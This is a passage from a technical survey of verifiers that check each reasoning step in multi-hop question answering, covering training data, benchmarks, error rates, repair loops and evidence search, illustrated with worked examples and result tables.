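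A decomposer can avoid both problems by asking a separate question about every hop. MARCH's decomposer is instead instructed to write one question for each critical number in the solver's answer, and the reply to each question has to be a bare number. It would ask about the population of Tucson, but not about the performer, his home state or the choice of city. It also has to copy enough context from the solver's answer to make each question unambiguous, so the checker sees the assumptions behind the solver's number even though it doesn't see the number itself.

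To catch other errors, a verifier must read the chain. A blind checker can find the nationalities of two directors, but it can't check whether the solver drew the right conclusion from them, repeated itself or used a fact too early. Procedural errors such as repetition and irrelevance made up 64.1% of the errors that SAFE detected. Many of these are harmless, so the figure overstates how much missing them matters.

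Chang and Geng show that a verifier can benefit from reading the solver's steps. Their auditor, which they call blind because it doesn't have the correct answer, reads the solver's reasoning and judges whether the steps support the conclusion. In one test they added a confident but wrong hint to mathematics problems, which lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 96.2% to 90.2%. After feedback from the auditor, accuracy rose to 96.6%. The researchers found that models often derived the correct answer and then replaced it with the hint, which a checker that saw only the final answer could not detect.

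A reasonable compromise for multi-hop questions would be to show the verifier the steps it has already accepted and hide only the new claim at first. The verifier could answer a question about the next hop from the passages, then see the solver's step and judge whether it agrees with that answer and whether it follows. This would extend the two-stage comparison that worked for biographies, but none of these papers tests it, and it would require an extra model call for each step.

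### Using the same evidence numbers

A verifier that checks citations must use the same passage numbers as the solver. In the Mingus question, Passage 6 gives the population of Tucson. If the software reorders the passages before it calls the verifier, a correct claim that cites Passage 6 will point to different text, and the verifier will reject it. This software error will look like a hallucination by the solver.

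Rao and colleagues guard against this with a stage between the solver and the verifier. It finds uncited claims, scores each against the retrieved evidence with a small matching model, and adds a citation if the score is above 0.4. The added citations use the same numbering as the solver's prompt, so each number refers to the text the solver saw. Otherwise, the verifier could flag valid claims as fabricated.

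The risk is greatest in systems that search again after a failed check, because new results can change the numbering of earlier passages. Permanent identifiers, like the evidence numbers in EvidenceLoop, avoid the problem. A blind checker that searches all the passages doesn't depend on the solver's numbering, but it won't detect when the solver cites the wrong passage for a true claim.

### Hiding the evidence to test a verdict

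A verifier can approve a claim without using the passage that the claim cites. It may recall the fact from training or accept the solver's confident wording. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib et al., 2026) describes a test for this. The test replaces the cited text with a placeholder such as "REDACTED", leaves the labels and layout unchanged, and runs the verifier again. If the verifier still approves the claim, its verdict probably didn't depend on that text.

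The size of the change can be measured in bits. Let *p* be the verifier's probability that the claim is supported when the text is visible, and *q* the probability when it is hidden. The divergence between them is

*D* = *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

Suppose a verifier gives the claim about Tucson's population a probability of 0.95 with the passage visible. If the probability falls to 0.10 when the passage is hidden, *D* is about 2.9 bits, and the passage made a large difference. If it falls only to 0.90, *D* is about 0.02 bits, and the verifier would probably have approved the claim without the passage.

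Another passage containing the same fact can distort the result, so a researcher has to hide every copy. The placeholder can also distort it by showing that something is missing, which tends to make the verifier less likely to approve claims. Karim and colleagues consider this conservative for their purpose because it leads them to flag more claims. But it is a problem for a researcher testing whether a verifier relies on memory, because a verifier that normally approves claims from memory might become less likely to approve them only when it sees the placeholder. Karim and colleagues suggest trying several methods, such as deleting the text or masking it at the same length, and relying on the least favorable result. It would also help to change 7,531 to another number, since a verifier that reads the passage should then reject the original claim.

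The same test could help settle the argument about confirmation bias. When the passage is hidden, a sighted verifier still sees the solver's claim and citation, while a blind checker sees only the question. If the sighted verifier kept approving claims when the blind checker could not answer the question, the solver's text would probably be the reason.

Karim and colleagues mainly tested a simpler task than answering questions about documents. Each prompt assigns a word to each of two keys, with filler text after each assignment, and ends with a question whose answer is the first word. With 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text) of filler, Qwen2.5-3B got none of 400 trials right. When the researchers repeated the correct assignment near the question, it got 399 right. If verifiers have the same weakness, placing the cited passage beside the claim could prevent some errors with little extra work.

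## Training the verifier and testing it on its own

Qwen3-8B is poor at checking its own reasoning, but it became a useful verifier after Kwon and colleagues trained it on labeled errors. The multi-hop benchmarks contain no examples of bad steps, so training a verifier requires producing them.

### How SAFE makes its training data

Kwon and colleagues first look for questions that the passages really answer. They use OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a teacher, a larger model that produces training data for a smaller one. For each question, they have the teacher:

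1. extract triples from the gold passages;
2. reread the passages up to twice and add any triples it missed;
3. merge different names for the same thing, such as "USA" and "United States";
4. search for an unbroken path of triples that leads to the answer.

If the teacher finds no path, the researchers discard the question. This removes 3% to 14% of questions, including some good ones, depending on the benchmark and split. One question that should be removed asks for the nationality of the director of the film *3000 Nights*. The passage calls her Palestinian, but the benchmark's answer is Lebanon. A verifier trained on a chain ending in "Lebanon" would learn to accept a conclusion that contradicts the evidence.

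The teacher then writes valid chains for a sample of the remaining questions, starting each with a plan. For MuSiQue, the plan follows the benchmark's own sub-questions. For the other two benchmarks, it depends on the type of question. For example, the plan for a question about which film has the older director is to find each director, find each birth date and compare the dates. The teacher carries out the plan one step at a time, using only the gold passages and citing them by number. This stage produced about 3,900 valid examples.

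To make a bad step, the teacher receives a valid chain, the step to corrupt and the definition of one error type. It rewrites only that step, in the same format. In the Mingus question, for example, the prompt might specify a contradictory claim for the step about Tucson, and the teacher might write that Phoenix is Arizona's second largest city. The teacher also writes a diagnosis of the error and guidance for fixing it. This stage produced about 7,600 examples, with errors in both early and late steps. Each label comes from the prompt, so an example is mislabeled if the teacher doesn't write the specified error.

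Solvers may not make the errors that a teacher invents. Kwon and colleagues therefore trained a first verifier on the invented errors and looked for its recurring failures, such as confusing similar names or mishandling numerical comparisons. The teacher wrote feedback for 848 hard cases of these kinds. The final set has 11,515 examples from 5,060 questions. The counts of valid and faulty examples already add up to that total, so they probably include the hard cases.

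The last stage is fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on new examples. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for two passes through the data with QLoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed at low precision and trains a small set of added weights. The verifier outputs an error type, a diagnosis and guidance for each step. About two thirds of its training examples contain an error. A decent solver makes errors far less often, so the verifier could reject too many good steps.

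### Which examples matter

Kwon and colleagues varied the training data and measured the effect on the solvers' answers. The table gives judged accuracy, averaged over five solvers.

| Verifier's training data | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 80.8 | 85.5 | 63.9 | 76.7 |
| Without the hard cases | 88.2 | 88.3 | 71.7 | 82.7 |
| Full set | 90.7 | 90.1 | 75.9 | 85.6 |
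| Full set plus discarded questions | 87.9 | 88.3 | 72.7 | 83.0 |

The hard cases are about 7% of the data but account for 2.9 of the 8.9 points that the verifier adds. Their effect ranged from 6.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.4 for Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers did not test adding 848 more invented errors instead, so some of the gain could come from having more data, although so small an increase seems unlikely to explain much of it.

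Adding 5,300 examples from the discarded questions lowered the verifier's accuracy by 2.6 points, almost as much as the hard cases had raised it. The loss might be smaller on unfiltered questions, because the test questions had passed the same filter as the standard training set, which favors a verifier trained only on filtered data.

In another test, the researchers removed one category of error at a time from the verifier's training data. Averaged over three solvers, accuracy fell by 2.1 points without attribution errors, 1.8 without procedural errors and 1.0 without logical errors. Each category helps, but the verifier kept most of its benefit when any one was removed.

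A verifier trained with a weaker teacher still improves accuracy. Three solvers averaged 76.0% with no verifier, 83.4% with gpt-oss-20b as the teacher, and 87.2% with gpt-oss-120b, so the weaker teacher gave about two thirds of the gain. This test used only 100 questions per benchmark, and the three-point gain for Qwen3-8B amounts to nine questions.

These results all concern final answers. SAFE's verifier judges each step, but its instructions also require it to tell the solver what to do next, even after a correct step. A verifier that judges steps poorly could still raise accuracy by giving good advice, so answer scores don't measure how many bad steps it catches.

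### Smaller verifiers with narrower jobs

A verifier that only classifies evidence is easier to test. In *HALT*, Roh and Han (2026) trained one to help a search system decide when to stop retrieving passages. It compares a claim about one hop with one retrieved sentence and labels the sentence a match, a partial match or null. For the claim that Charles Mingus was born in Nogales, Arizona, the sentence that gives his birthplace is a match, any other sentence from the same page is a partial match, and a sentence from a distractor is null.

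This scheme needs no teacher model because a program can assign the labels from the supporting sentences already marked in HotpotQA. Roh and Han fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 9,626 claim-sentence pairs from 4,903 questions. The fine-tuned model reached a macro-F1 of 0.930 across the three labels on pairs from questions outside the training set.

That score partly reflects an easy task. The input gives both the page where the claim should appear and the page the sentence came from, and a mismatch is a strong sign of a null label. In a test on 2WikiMultihopQA, the verifier gave the correct label an average probability of 0.99 for null pairs, but only 0.71 for matches and 0.75 for partial matches. Most of its errors came from confusing matches with partial matches.

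The training claims come from the gold sentences, so the verifier might learn to look for shared words. Roh and Han tested this by shuffling the words in the retrieved text. The share of HotpotQA questions on which the verifier found a match for every hop fell from 67.6% to 7.7%, so shared words alone don't explain its verdicts. The training claims are also all true, which is a more serious limitation. The verifier is never trained on a claim that gets a name or date wrong, and it has no label for a sentence that contradicts the claim.

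Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, used DeBERTa-v3-large, a model with only 435 million parameters, to predict whether the retrieved passages contain the answer to one hop's sub-question. The model's input includes the sub-question and the passages but nothing the solver wrote, so on the last hop of the Mingus question it would give the same verdict whether the solver answered 7,531 or 10,611. It can detect missing evidence, but it can't replace a verifier that reads the solver's claims.

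A larger model, GPT-4.1-mini, labeled 46,610 hops from MuSiQue as answerable or not from the passages, to train the predictor. String matching, which only checks whether the expected answer appears in the passages, is simpler but can count a hop as answerable when it isn't. For example, a passage about Tucson can contain "Arizona" without mentioning Mingus. String matching counted 59.8% of the hops in the test set as answerable, while GPT-4.1-mini counted 49.1%.

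The predictor agreed with GPT-4.1-mini's labels on 79.4% of the test hops. A version without the passages agreed on 63.6%, compared with 50.9% for always choosing the more common label, so the wording of a sub-question partly predicts the label. The predictor's input is cut off at 1,500 characters, or roughly 250 words. A solver that retrieves three passages per hop can exceed that limit, which may account for some of the errors.

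Training the predictor cost about $80 in rented computing time. Mo and colleagues also tested an even cheaper method, which flags hops with low keyword-search scores. The number of hops this method flagged in a question had a correlation of −0.25 with a correct final answer, slightly stronger than the trained predictor's −0.22. Counting only the hops that both methods flagged gave −0.28. All of these correlations are too weak to identify which individual questions will fail.

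### Moving a verifier to another dataset

SAFE's training data covers all three benchmarks, so its results don't show how well it would transfer to a new one. The smaller verifiers provide better evidence of transfer. Roh and Han moved their verifier from HotpotQA to 2WikiMultihopQA without retraining, and its macro-F1 was 0.940, slightly higher than on HotpotQA. The verifier had not memorized the pages, since only 2.3% of the pages in the 2WikiMultihopQA sample had appeared in its training data.

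Transfer in the opposite direction was worse. A verifier trained on 2WikiMultihopQA scored 0.911 on that dataset and 0.859 on HotpotQA. It had only 100 training steps instead of 1,000, so the comparison doesn't show that HotpotQA is the better source of training data. The same program labeled both datasets, so these tests measured transfer to new text but not to a new definition of support.

The hop predictor transferred less reliably. When trained only on MuSiQue, it flagged 30.7% of HotpotQA hops, and extra searches for those hops raised answer accuracy by 5.1 points. Retraining it on HotpotQA increased the gain to 8.7 points. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the MuSiQue version flagged no hops. This was a failure to transfer, but a dataset with no missing evidence would also produce a flag rate of zero.

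After retraining on 2WikiMultihopQA, the predictor flagged 54.1% of hops and agreed with GPT-4.1-mini's labels 97.4% of the time. Despite this high agreement, the flags were not useful, since extra searches raised answer accuracy only from 78.8% to 78.9%. Mo and colleagues suggest that most of the flags did not mark real gaps in the evidence. The solver may also have learned many of the answers in training.

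Before using a verifier on new data, a researcher should test it on a small labeled sample that includes known errors. A change in the flag rate is a warning sign, but the researcher needs the labels to tell whether the verifier or the data has changed.

### What theory assumes and proves

In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) study what a verifier can learn in principle. In their model, the learner starts with a set of candidate verifiers. It reads one reasoning chain at a time and either names the first bad step or declares the chain sound, and an expert then reveals the correct verdict. The learner misses an error if it names a step too late, because it has already accepted a bad step, and raises a false alarm if it names one too early.

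The model's assumptions are that the question and the earlier steps are enough to judge each new step, that the expert is always right, and that one of the candidates always agrees with the expert. The last assumption is hard to satisfy in ordinary language. For example, people could reasonably disagree about whether a passage that gives Mingus's birthplace establishes where he is "from".

Suppose there are 1,024 candidates. If the learner follows the majority vote of the candidates that have not yet been wrong, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most 10 mistakes. If it must never miss an error, it has to reject a step whenever any remaining candidate rejects it. Each false alarm may then eliminate only one candidate, so the learner may raise up to 1,023 false alarms.

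Permitting even one missed error changes this dramatically. With *n* candidates and at most *k* missed errors, the total number of mistakes need not exceed the largest *m* that satisfies

C(*m*, 0) + C(*m*, 1) + … + C(*m*, *k* + 1) ≤ *n*,

where C(*m*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *m*. For 1,024 candidates, the limit is 1,023 mistakes when *k* is 0, 44 when *k* is 1, and 18 when *k* is 2. These are worst-case guarantees, so they don't predict the error rate of a model like Qwen3-8B, but they show why a demand for no missed errors can be so expensive.

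Balcan and colleagues also prove that a verifier can greatly improve a weak solver. If a solver gets each step right half the time, it completes a four-step chain correctly 6% of the time. With a perfect verifier and up to ten attempts per step, its success rate rises to 99.6%. If the verifier instead accepts 20% of bad steps and rejects 5% of good ones, independently each time, the success rate is about 47%. Most failures come from bad steps that the verifier accepts.

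In the paper's general result, the combined system either completes a chain or answers "I don't know". The limit on its rate of wrong chains depends on the verifier's missed errors, while false alarms make the system answer "I don't know" more often. This is a reason to treat missed errors as more serious than false alarms, if another attempt takes little compute and the solver can produce a correct step.

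A third result concerns where the training examples come from. When a verifier wrongly rejects a good step, the solver may respond with an unusual error. A perfect verifier never rejects a good step, so records of a solver working with one would never contain that error. Balcan and colleagues construct a case in which a verifier trained only on such records must either reject a substantial share of good steps or miss many more errors than one trained on the consequences of its own verdicts. SAFE applies a similar idea, choosing its hard cases after studying a trained verifier's failures.

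Software could replace the expert if a dataset listed every correct chain for a question. A step would then be correct exactly when the chain so far matched the beginning of a listed chain. Multi-hop benchmarks come close to this by supplying a gold chain. But a solver can compare two directors in either order and word each step in many ways, so the software would also have to recognize equivalent chains.

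### From error rates to interrupted chains

Suppose a solver writes 1,000 steps and 10% of them are bad. A verifier that catches 80% of the bad steps and flags 5% of the good ones will catch 80 bad steps, miss 20 and raise 45 false alarms. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 80 out of 125, or 64%. Among the 875 steps it accepts, 2.3% are bad, down from 10% before checking.

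False alarms add up over the steps of a chain, as they do over the claims in a finely split sentence. If each step has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the verifier interrupts 19% of sound four-step chains (1 − 0.95⁴). An interruption does harm if it leads the solver to replace a correct claim with a wrong one, but the solver may simply restate the step.

Precision also depends on how often the solver makes mistakes. The next table applies the same verifier to three solvers.

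| Bad steps per 1,000 | Caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 for bad steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 360 | about 28 | 93% | 0.86 |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% | 0.71 |
| 20 | 16 | 49 | 25% | 0.38 |

With the best solver, three out of four flags are wrong, even though the verifier is no worse at judging any given step. A test report should therefore give the missed error rate and the false alarm rate separately. Researchers can then use both rates to estimate precision for any solver whose errors are about as hard to detect as those in the test.

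### Testing on labeled steps

Measuring those rates requires chains in which someone has judged every step. Jacovi and colleagues published an early collection of such chains, REVEAL, in 2024. According to *GRACE*, models answered from memory, and the researchers retrieved Wikipedia passages for the annotators afterwards. An "unsupported" label could therefore mean that the search had missed the right passage. REVEAL separated factual support from logical correctness, but it did not classify errors by cause.

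In *GRACE*, models receive the passages before they reason, as a solver does in the usual multi-hop setting. The benchmark uses chains from ten models, with questions from MuSiQue (three and four hops only), 2WikiMultihopQA, and two datasets of logic questions from standardized exams. Three judge models labeled about 160,000 chains, and all three agreed on whether a step was faithful for 79.2% of the steps.

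The training set comes mainly from chains on which the judges agreed, and the test set consists of 437 chains (2,044 steps) on which they disagreed. Two people labeled each chain independently, and a fifth annotator settled their disagreements. The next table gives F1 scores for classifying steps as faithful or unfaithful.

| Model | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.5 | 82.5 |
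| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 78.1 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 75.5 | 83.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 72.6 | 81.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning | 75.7 | 78.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.4 | 55.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning | 75.7 | 79.1 |

The small models are close to useless as verifiers before fine-tuning. In this test set, 44% of the MuSiQue steps and 49% of the 2WikiMultihopQA steps are unfaithful. If the F1 scores are for detecting unfaithful steps, a verifier that flagged every step would score about 61 on MuSiQue and 66 on 2WikiMultihopQA. The table doesn't include OpenAI's newer GPT-6 family, so the best current scores are probably higher.

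Fine-tuning brings the small models close to the large ones on multi-hop questions but not on the logic exams, where the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B averaged 65.1 and Gemini-3.1-Pro averaged 83.6. Small verifiers may therefore be better at checking facts against passages than at checking the comparisons and inferences that connect those facts.

The way a verifier is tested also affects its score. Gemma-4-31B scored 77.3 on the multi-hop questions when it saw the whole chain, but 65.2 when it judged one step at a time and saw only the earlier steps. Qwen3.5-27B and the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B showed almost no loss. A verifier that has to intervene while the solver is writing can't see later steps, so researchers should test it without them. Removing the descriptions of error types from the prompt lowered Gemma-4-31B's score by 7.4 points and Qwen3.5-27B's by 2.6.

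Label errors limit what any test can show. The human annotators of *GRACE* reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For this mix of steps, that implies they disagreed on roughly 9% of the steps before the fifth annotator stepped in. In the hop data of Mo and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini disagreed with human labels on 8% of 200 examples. Among the hops for which the search had retrieved the supporting paragraph listed in MuSiQue, the model judged 18% unanswerable.

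Even a small number of wrong labels can distort the missed error rate when bad steps are rare. If 3% of the labels are wrong at random in the earlier example of 1,000 steps with 100 bad ones, annotators will have marked 27 good steps as bad and 3 bad steps as good. A perfect verifier would flag 97 of the 124 steps labeled bad and appear to miss 22% of the errors. If 450 of the 1,000 steps were bad, it would appear to miss only about 4% at the same rate of labeling mistakes. Before concluding that a verifier misses many errors, a researcher should reread the steps it supposedly missed.

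### Which steps are hardest to judge

The clearest difficulty is a passage on the right subject that doesn't contain the needed fact. Mo and colleagues give the example of a sub-question about where Trey Parker was born and a passage that names him only as a creator of *South Park*. Roh and Han's verifier had the same difficulty and confused matches and partial matches. In *GRACE*, unsupported claims made up 46% of the errors in the multi-hop part of the test set, compared with about 40% in a broader sample of multi-hop errors. The difference is weak evidence that judges disagree about unsupported claims more often than about other errors.

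Similar names also cause trouble, as in SAFE's example of Lake Eden and the place called Eden. So do numerical comparisons, which may require a verifier to do arithmetic as well as find the figures. Kwon and colleagues added hard cases for problems like these, which helped most on MuSiQue, where accuracy rose by 4.2 points.

Identifying the type of error is harder than noticing that a step is wrong. On the MuSiQue part of *GRACE*, GPT-5.4 scored 80.5 for detecting unfaithful steps but only 53.5 for classifying the errors. Human annotators also agreed less often about the type, with a kappa of 0.75. A verifier can therefore reject a step correctly and still misidentify the error, as the self-check did with the step about Phoenix in the Mingus question.

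## Checking and repairing steps while the answer is being written

A verifier that detects a bad step improves the answer only if the solver then replaces that step with a better one. In SAFE, the verifier checks each step as soon as the solver writes it, so the solver can correct a wrong person or city before any later hop depends on it.

### SAFE's loop

At each step, the verifier receives the question *q*, the passages *P* and the chain so far, *s*₁ to *s*ₜ. It returns three outputs:

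(*y*ₜ, *d*ₜ, *g*ₜ) = *F*(*q*, *P*, *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ)

*F* is the verifier, which Kwon and colleagues trained on labeled errors. The verdict *y*ₜ is either "correct" or one of SAFE's ten error types, and the diagnosis *d*ₜ explains the verdict. The guidance *g*ₜ is an instruction to the solver that describes how to repair a bad step or, if the step was good, what to do next.

If the verdict is "correct", the step is added to the chain and the solver writes the next one. Otherwise the solver uses the feedback to try again, up to three times per step. It can write at most ten steps. Kwon and colleagues set the solver to always choose the most likely next word, so the same prompt should produce the same step. A retry differs from the first attempt only because the feedback has changed the prompt.

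Kwon and colleagues use the film question from the earlier discussion of error types to compare SAFE with a solver that checks its own steps. The question asks which film's director died earlier, the 2009 comedy *Un'estate ai Caraibi* or the 1926 film *Her Honor, the Governor*. Both runs begin with the same true statement, that Chester Withey died on October 6, 1939.

The self-check accepts this step and recommends finding the date of Carlo Vanzina's death. The solver finds it (July 8, 2018) and correctly concludes that Withey died first. It then answers "Chester Withey", which is wrong because the question asked for a film, even though every claim in the chain is true.

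SAFE's run goes differently:

1. The verifier rejects the statement about Withey's death because the solver has not yet connected him to either film. Its guidance is to identify the director of *Her Honor, the Governor* from Passage 4.
2. The solver replaces the step with the claim that Withey directed that film, and the verifier accepts it.
3. Over the next three steps, the solver identifies Vanzina as the other director and finds both dates of death.
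4. The solver compares the dates.
5. The verifier tells the solver to state which film has the director who died earlier, and the solver answers *Her Honor, the Governor*.

Kwon and colleagues attribute the self-checking solver's mistake to the missing link in its first step. That is plausible, but SAFE's solver was also reminded to name a film just before it answered. The same reminder might have prevented the self-checking solver's mistake without any earlier repair.

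### Accuracy with and without the verifier

The main test used the same five solvers and 3,000 questions as the self-checking comparison. The table gives judged accuracy, averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Solver | No verifier | SAFE | Gain over the solver's best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8 | 86.2 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.7 | 85.6 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 85.4 | 11.1 |
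| Qwen3-8B | 80.6 | 86.3 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.0 | 84.3 | 6.3 |
| Average | 76.7 | 85.6 | 7.3 |

The paper's headline gain of 8.8 points is the difference between the average with SAFE and the average with no verifier. The mean gain over each solver's own best baseline is 7.3 points. The two figures differ because of Llama, whose best baseline is its self-checking score of 74.3, which looked like a reporting mistake in the comparison of self-checking results. If it is a mistake, Llama gained 18.8 points and the mean gain is 8.8 by both measures.

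The choice of judge matters more than this correction. The main judge, gpt-oss-120b, also wrote the verifier's training data, so it might favor answers from chains that the verifier had guided. But with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, the verifier raised the average from 73.2% to 85.0%, a gain of 11.7 points, which is larger than the gain under the main judge. This is good evidence that the improvement is not an artifact of one judge.

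The gains also differ by benchmark. Average accuracy rose from 80.8% to 90.8% on 2WikiMultihopQA, from 85.5% to 90.3% on HotpotQA, and from 63.9% to 75.6% on MuSiQue. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the verifier helps most on MuSiQue because errors accumulate over its longer chains. But the solvers also got the most answers wrong on MuSiQue, so there were more to fix. SAFE eliminated about a third of the wrong answers on both MuSiQue and HotpotQA, and about half on 2WikiMultihopQA. By that measure, it was no more effective on MuSiQue's longer chains than on HotpotQA's two-hop questions.

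Comparisons with earlier systems are less informative. On MuSiQue with Llama-3.1-8B as the solver, DTKG, which checks reasoning against a graph of facts, has a published accuracy of 83.0%, compared with 75.3% for SAFE. But DTKG's exact match was only 18.5, compared with 51.8 for SAFE, so the two papers probably used judges of very different strictness to measure accuracy.

The five solvers started 14 points apart but finished within two points of one another with SAFE. Kwon and colleagues take this as a sign that the gains come from verification and not from any particular solver. It could also mean that the verifier is answering part of the question itself, since its guidance sometimes contains the missing fact.

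Stronger solvers gained less. The next table gives accuracy without and with SAFE on 100 questions per benchmark.

| Solver | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94 → 94 | 90 → 94 | 71 → 76 | 85.0 → 88.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 85 → 97 | 93 → 93 | 82 → 80 | 86.7 → 90.0 |

These average gains are nine and ten questions out of 300. GPT-5.4 mini's gain comes entirely from 2WikiMultihopQA, where self-checking had already raised its score from 85 to 92. The drop on MuSiQue is two questions and could easily be due to chance. But a real loss would not be surprising when an 8-billion-parameter verifier checks a better solver, because a larger share of the verifier's flags will be false alarms.

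### Diagnosis, guidance and ignored feedback

To find out which part of the feedback helps, Kwon and colleagues gave three solvers the diagnosis alone, the guidance alone, or both.

| Solver | No verifier | Diagnosis only | Guidance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8 | 81.9 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 77.9 | 85.4 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.6 | 84.3 | 85.9 | 86.3 |
| Average | 75.0 | 81.4 | 85.6 | 86.0 |

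Guidance alone achieved nearly the full gain, and diagnosis alone achieved a little more than half. Adding diagnosis to guidance gained only 0.4 points on average, and it lowered Llama's accuracy on MuSiQue from 77.2% to 75.3%.

The guidance also plans the solver's next step after a correct one, so the comparison covers more than two ways of describing an error. None of the three versions returned only a verdict, so the test doesn't show how much a solver would gain from being told only that a step was wrong.

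Kwon and colleagues saw cases in which the verifier gave an accurate diagnosis and explicit guidance, but the solver failed to apply them. The error then stayed in the chain, or the solver repeated it. Kwon and colleagues list this among SAFE's limitations but don't report how often it happened.

The feedback test gives indirect evidence of how well solvers repair rejected steps. Llama gained 7.5 points, Gemma 3.6 and Qwen3-8B 1.6 when they received guidance instead of a diagnosis. Llama may be the worst of the three at using an explanation of an error to fix it, although it can follow a direct instruction. Raising the retry limit above three brought little benefit and sometimes lowered accuracy slightly, which suggests that a solver rarely fixes a step after several failed attempts. A researcher could measure this directly by sampling correct rejections and counting how many the solver repairs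 on each retry.

### How much repair improves a chain

The repair rate matters as much as the detection rate. Suppose 10% of a solver's steps are bad, the verifier catches 80% of them, and the solver repairs 70% of the ones it catches. The solver then fixes 5.6% of all steps (0.10 × 0.80 × 0.70), which leaves 4.4% bad. If errors are independent and false alarms do no harm, a four-step chain has no errors 84% of the time (0.956⁴), up from 66% without a verifier.

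The next table varies these invented figures. Where false alarms do harm, it assumes that the verifier flags 5% of good steps.

| Case | Bad steps left | Four-step chains without errors |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 10.0% | 66% |
| 80% caught, 70% of those repaired | 4.4% | 84% |
| Same, but one false alarm in five ruins a good step | 5.3% | 80% |
| Same, but every false alarm ruins a good step | 8.9% | 69% |
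| 100% caught, 70% of those repaired | 3.0% | 89% |
| 80% caught, 100% of those repaired | 2.0% | 92% |

In this example, perfect repair would help more than perfect detection. False alarms do little harm if the solver keeps its correct claims when the checker flags them, but a solver that changes every flagged claim loses most of the benefit of checking.

Of all steps, 4.4% remain bad. The verifier missed 2.0%, and the solver failed to repair the other 2.4% after the verifier correctly rejected them. Because the unrepaired steps were flagged, the system could decline to answer instead of building on them.

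### The cost of checking every step

SAFE's solver made seven attempts on the film question, with one step rejected and six accepted. Checking each attempt brought the total to 14 model calls, compared with eight for the self-checking run. SAFE's total is close to typical. In tests of different limits, it reached more than 84% accuracy with fewer than 15 calls per question on average. Self-checking needed many more calls as the retry limit rose, without a comparable gain in accuracy.

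The default of ten steps and three retries per step was a compromise between accuracy and the number of model calls. Allowing 13 steps raised accuracy only from 84.40% to 84.71%. At the default, a solver that used every retry on every step would need 40 calls, and the verifier would need another 40.

Each call includes the passages, and processing them again every time would take a lot of computation. SAFE avoids most of that work with prefix caching, which stores a model's internal calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when the next prompt begins the same way. The table shows token counts, in millions, for 3,000 questions.

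| Model | Total | Reused from cache | Newly processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | 43.8 | 32.9 | 10.9 |
| Verifier | 100.4 | 95.4 | 5.0 |
| Both | 144.2 | 128.3 | 15.9 |

That is about 48,000 tokens per question, of which about 5,300 are new. The saving depends on keeping the instructions, passages and question in the same order at the start of every prompt. Caching doesn't remove the wait, because the verifier can't check a step until the solver has finished it, and the solver can't continue until it has the verdict.

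Much of this effort goes into procedural errors such as repetition, which often aren't false claims. Catching them is still useful because the solver has only ten steps. Most of the detected errors come early in the chain, so the solver usually has enough steps left to recover.

### Other responses to a failed check

Rewriting a step won't help if the passages lack the fact it needs. SAFE can search for the missing passage, and other systems respond to failed checks differently. HALT (Roh and Han) lets a solver stop searching only when it has evidence for every hop. EvidenceLoop, from *Demystifying Deep Search*, rejects whole answers. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the solver go back when a theorem prover, a program that checks formal logic, doesn't confirm a step. In SAVER, from *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a model repairs its own reasoning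 before it acts.

| Response | System | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a missing passage | SAFE | Judged accuracy rose from 44.9% to 85.8% |
| Continue searching until every hop has evidence | HALT | Exact match rose 2.8 to 7.1 points |
| Reject the whole answer and give reasons | EvidenceLoop | Correct answers rose from 20.5% to 28.5% |
| Go back to the failed step | LogicTrack | Accuracy rose from 66.5% to 69.3% |
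| Edit flawed steps before acting | SAVER | Exact match was 44.0 without repair and 43.7 with it |

The sizes of these gains can't be compared because the tasks and baselines differ. In particular, SAFE's 41-point gain comes from restoring evidence that the researchers had deliberately removed.

### Searching for missing evidence

In that test, Kwon and colleagues removed one gold passage from each question. They also added an error type for missing evidence and trained the verifier to write a search query when it found a gap. If the passage with Mingus's birthplace were missing, for example, the query might be "Where was Mingus born?" A keyword search then added the three best matches from the full collection of passages.

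The researchers ran this on 100 questions per benchmark with three solvers. Accuracy with the search was 85.8%, almost the same as these solvers' 86.0% average in the main test with every gold passage present. The search worked best on 2WikiMultihopQA, where average accuracy rose from 37% to 93%. On MuSiQue it rose from 43% to 76%.

This is an easy form of the problem, because each question lacked exactly one passage and the search collection contained it. At baseline, the solvers still gave the right answer 44.9% of the time without a passage they needed. Some distractors may have contained the missing fact, and a solver can guess the answer to a comparison question, but many of these correct answers were probably spurious.

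A solver that searches for all its evidence also needs a rule for when to stop. HALT starts with a list of expected claims, one for each hop. After every search, its verifier compares the new sentences with each claim and keeps the best label found so far for that claim. The solver stops as soon as every claim has a match. In the Mingus question, it would keep searching if it had evidence for his birthplace and Arizona's second largest city but not for the 1900 population.

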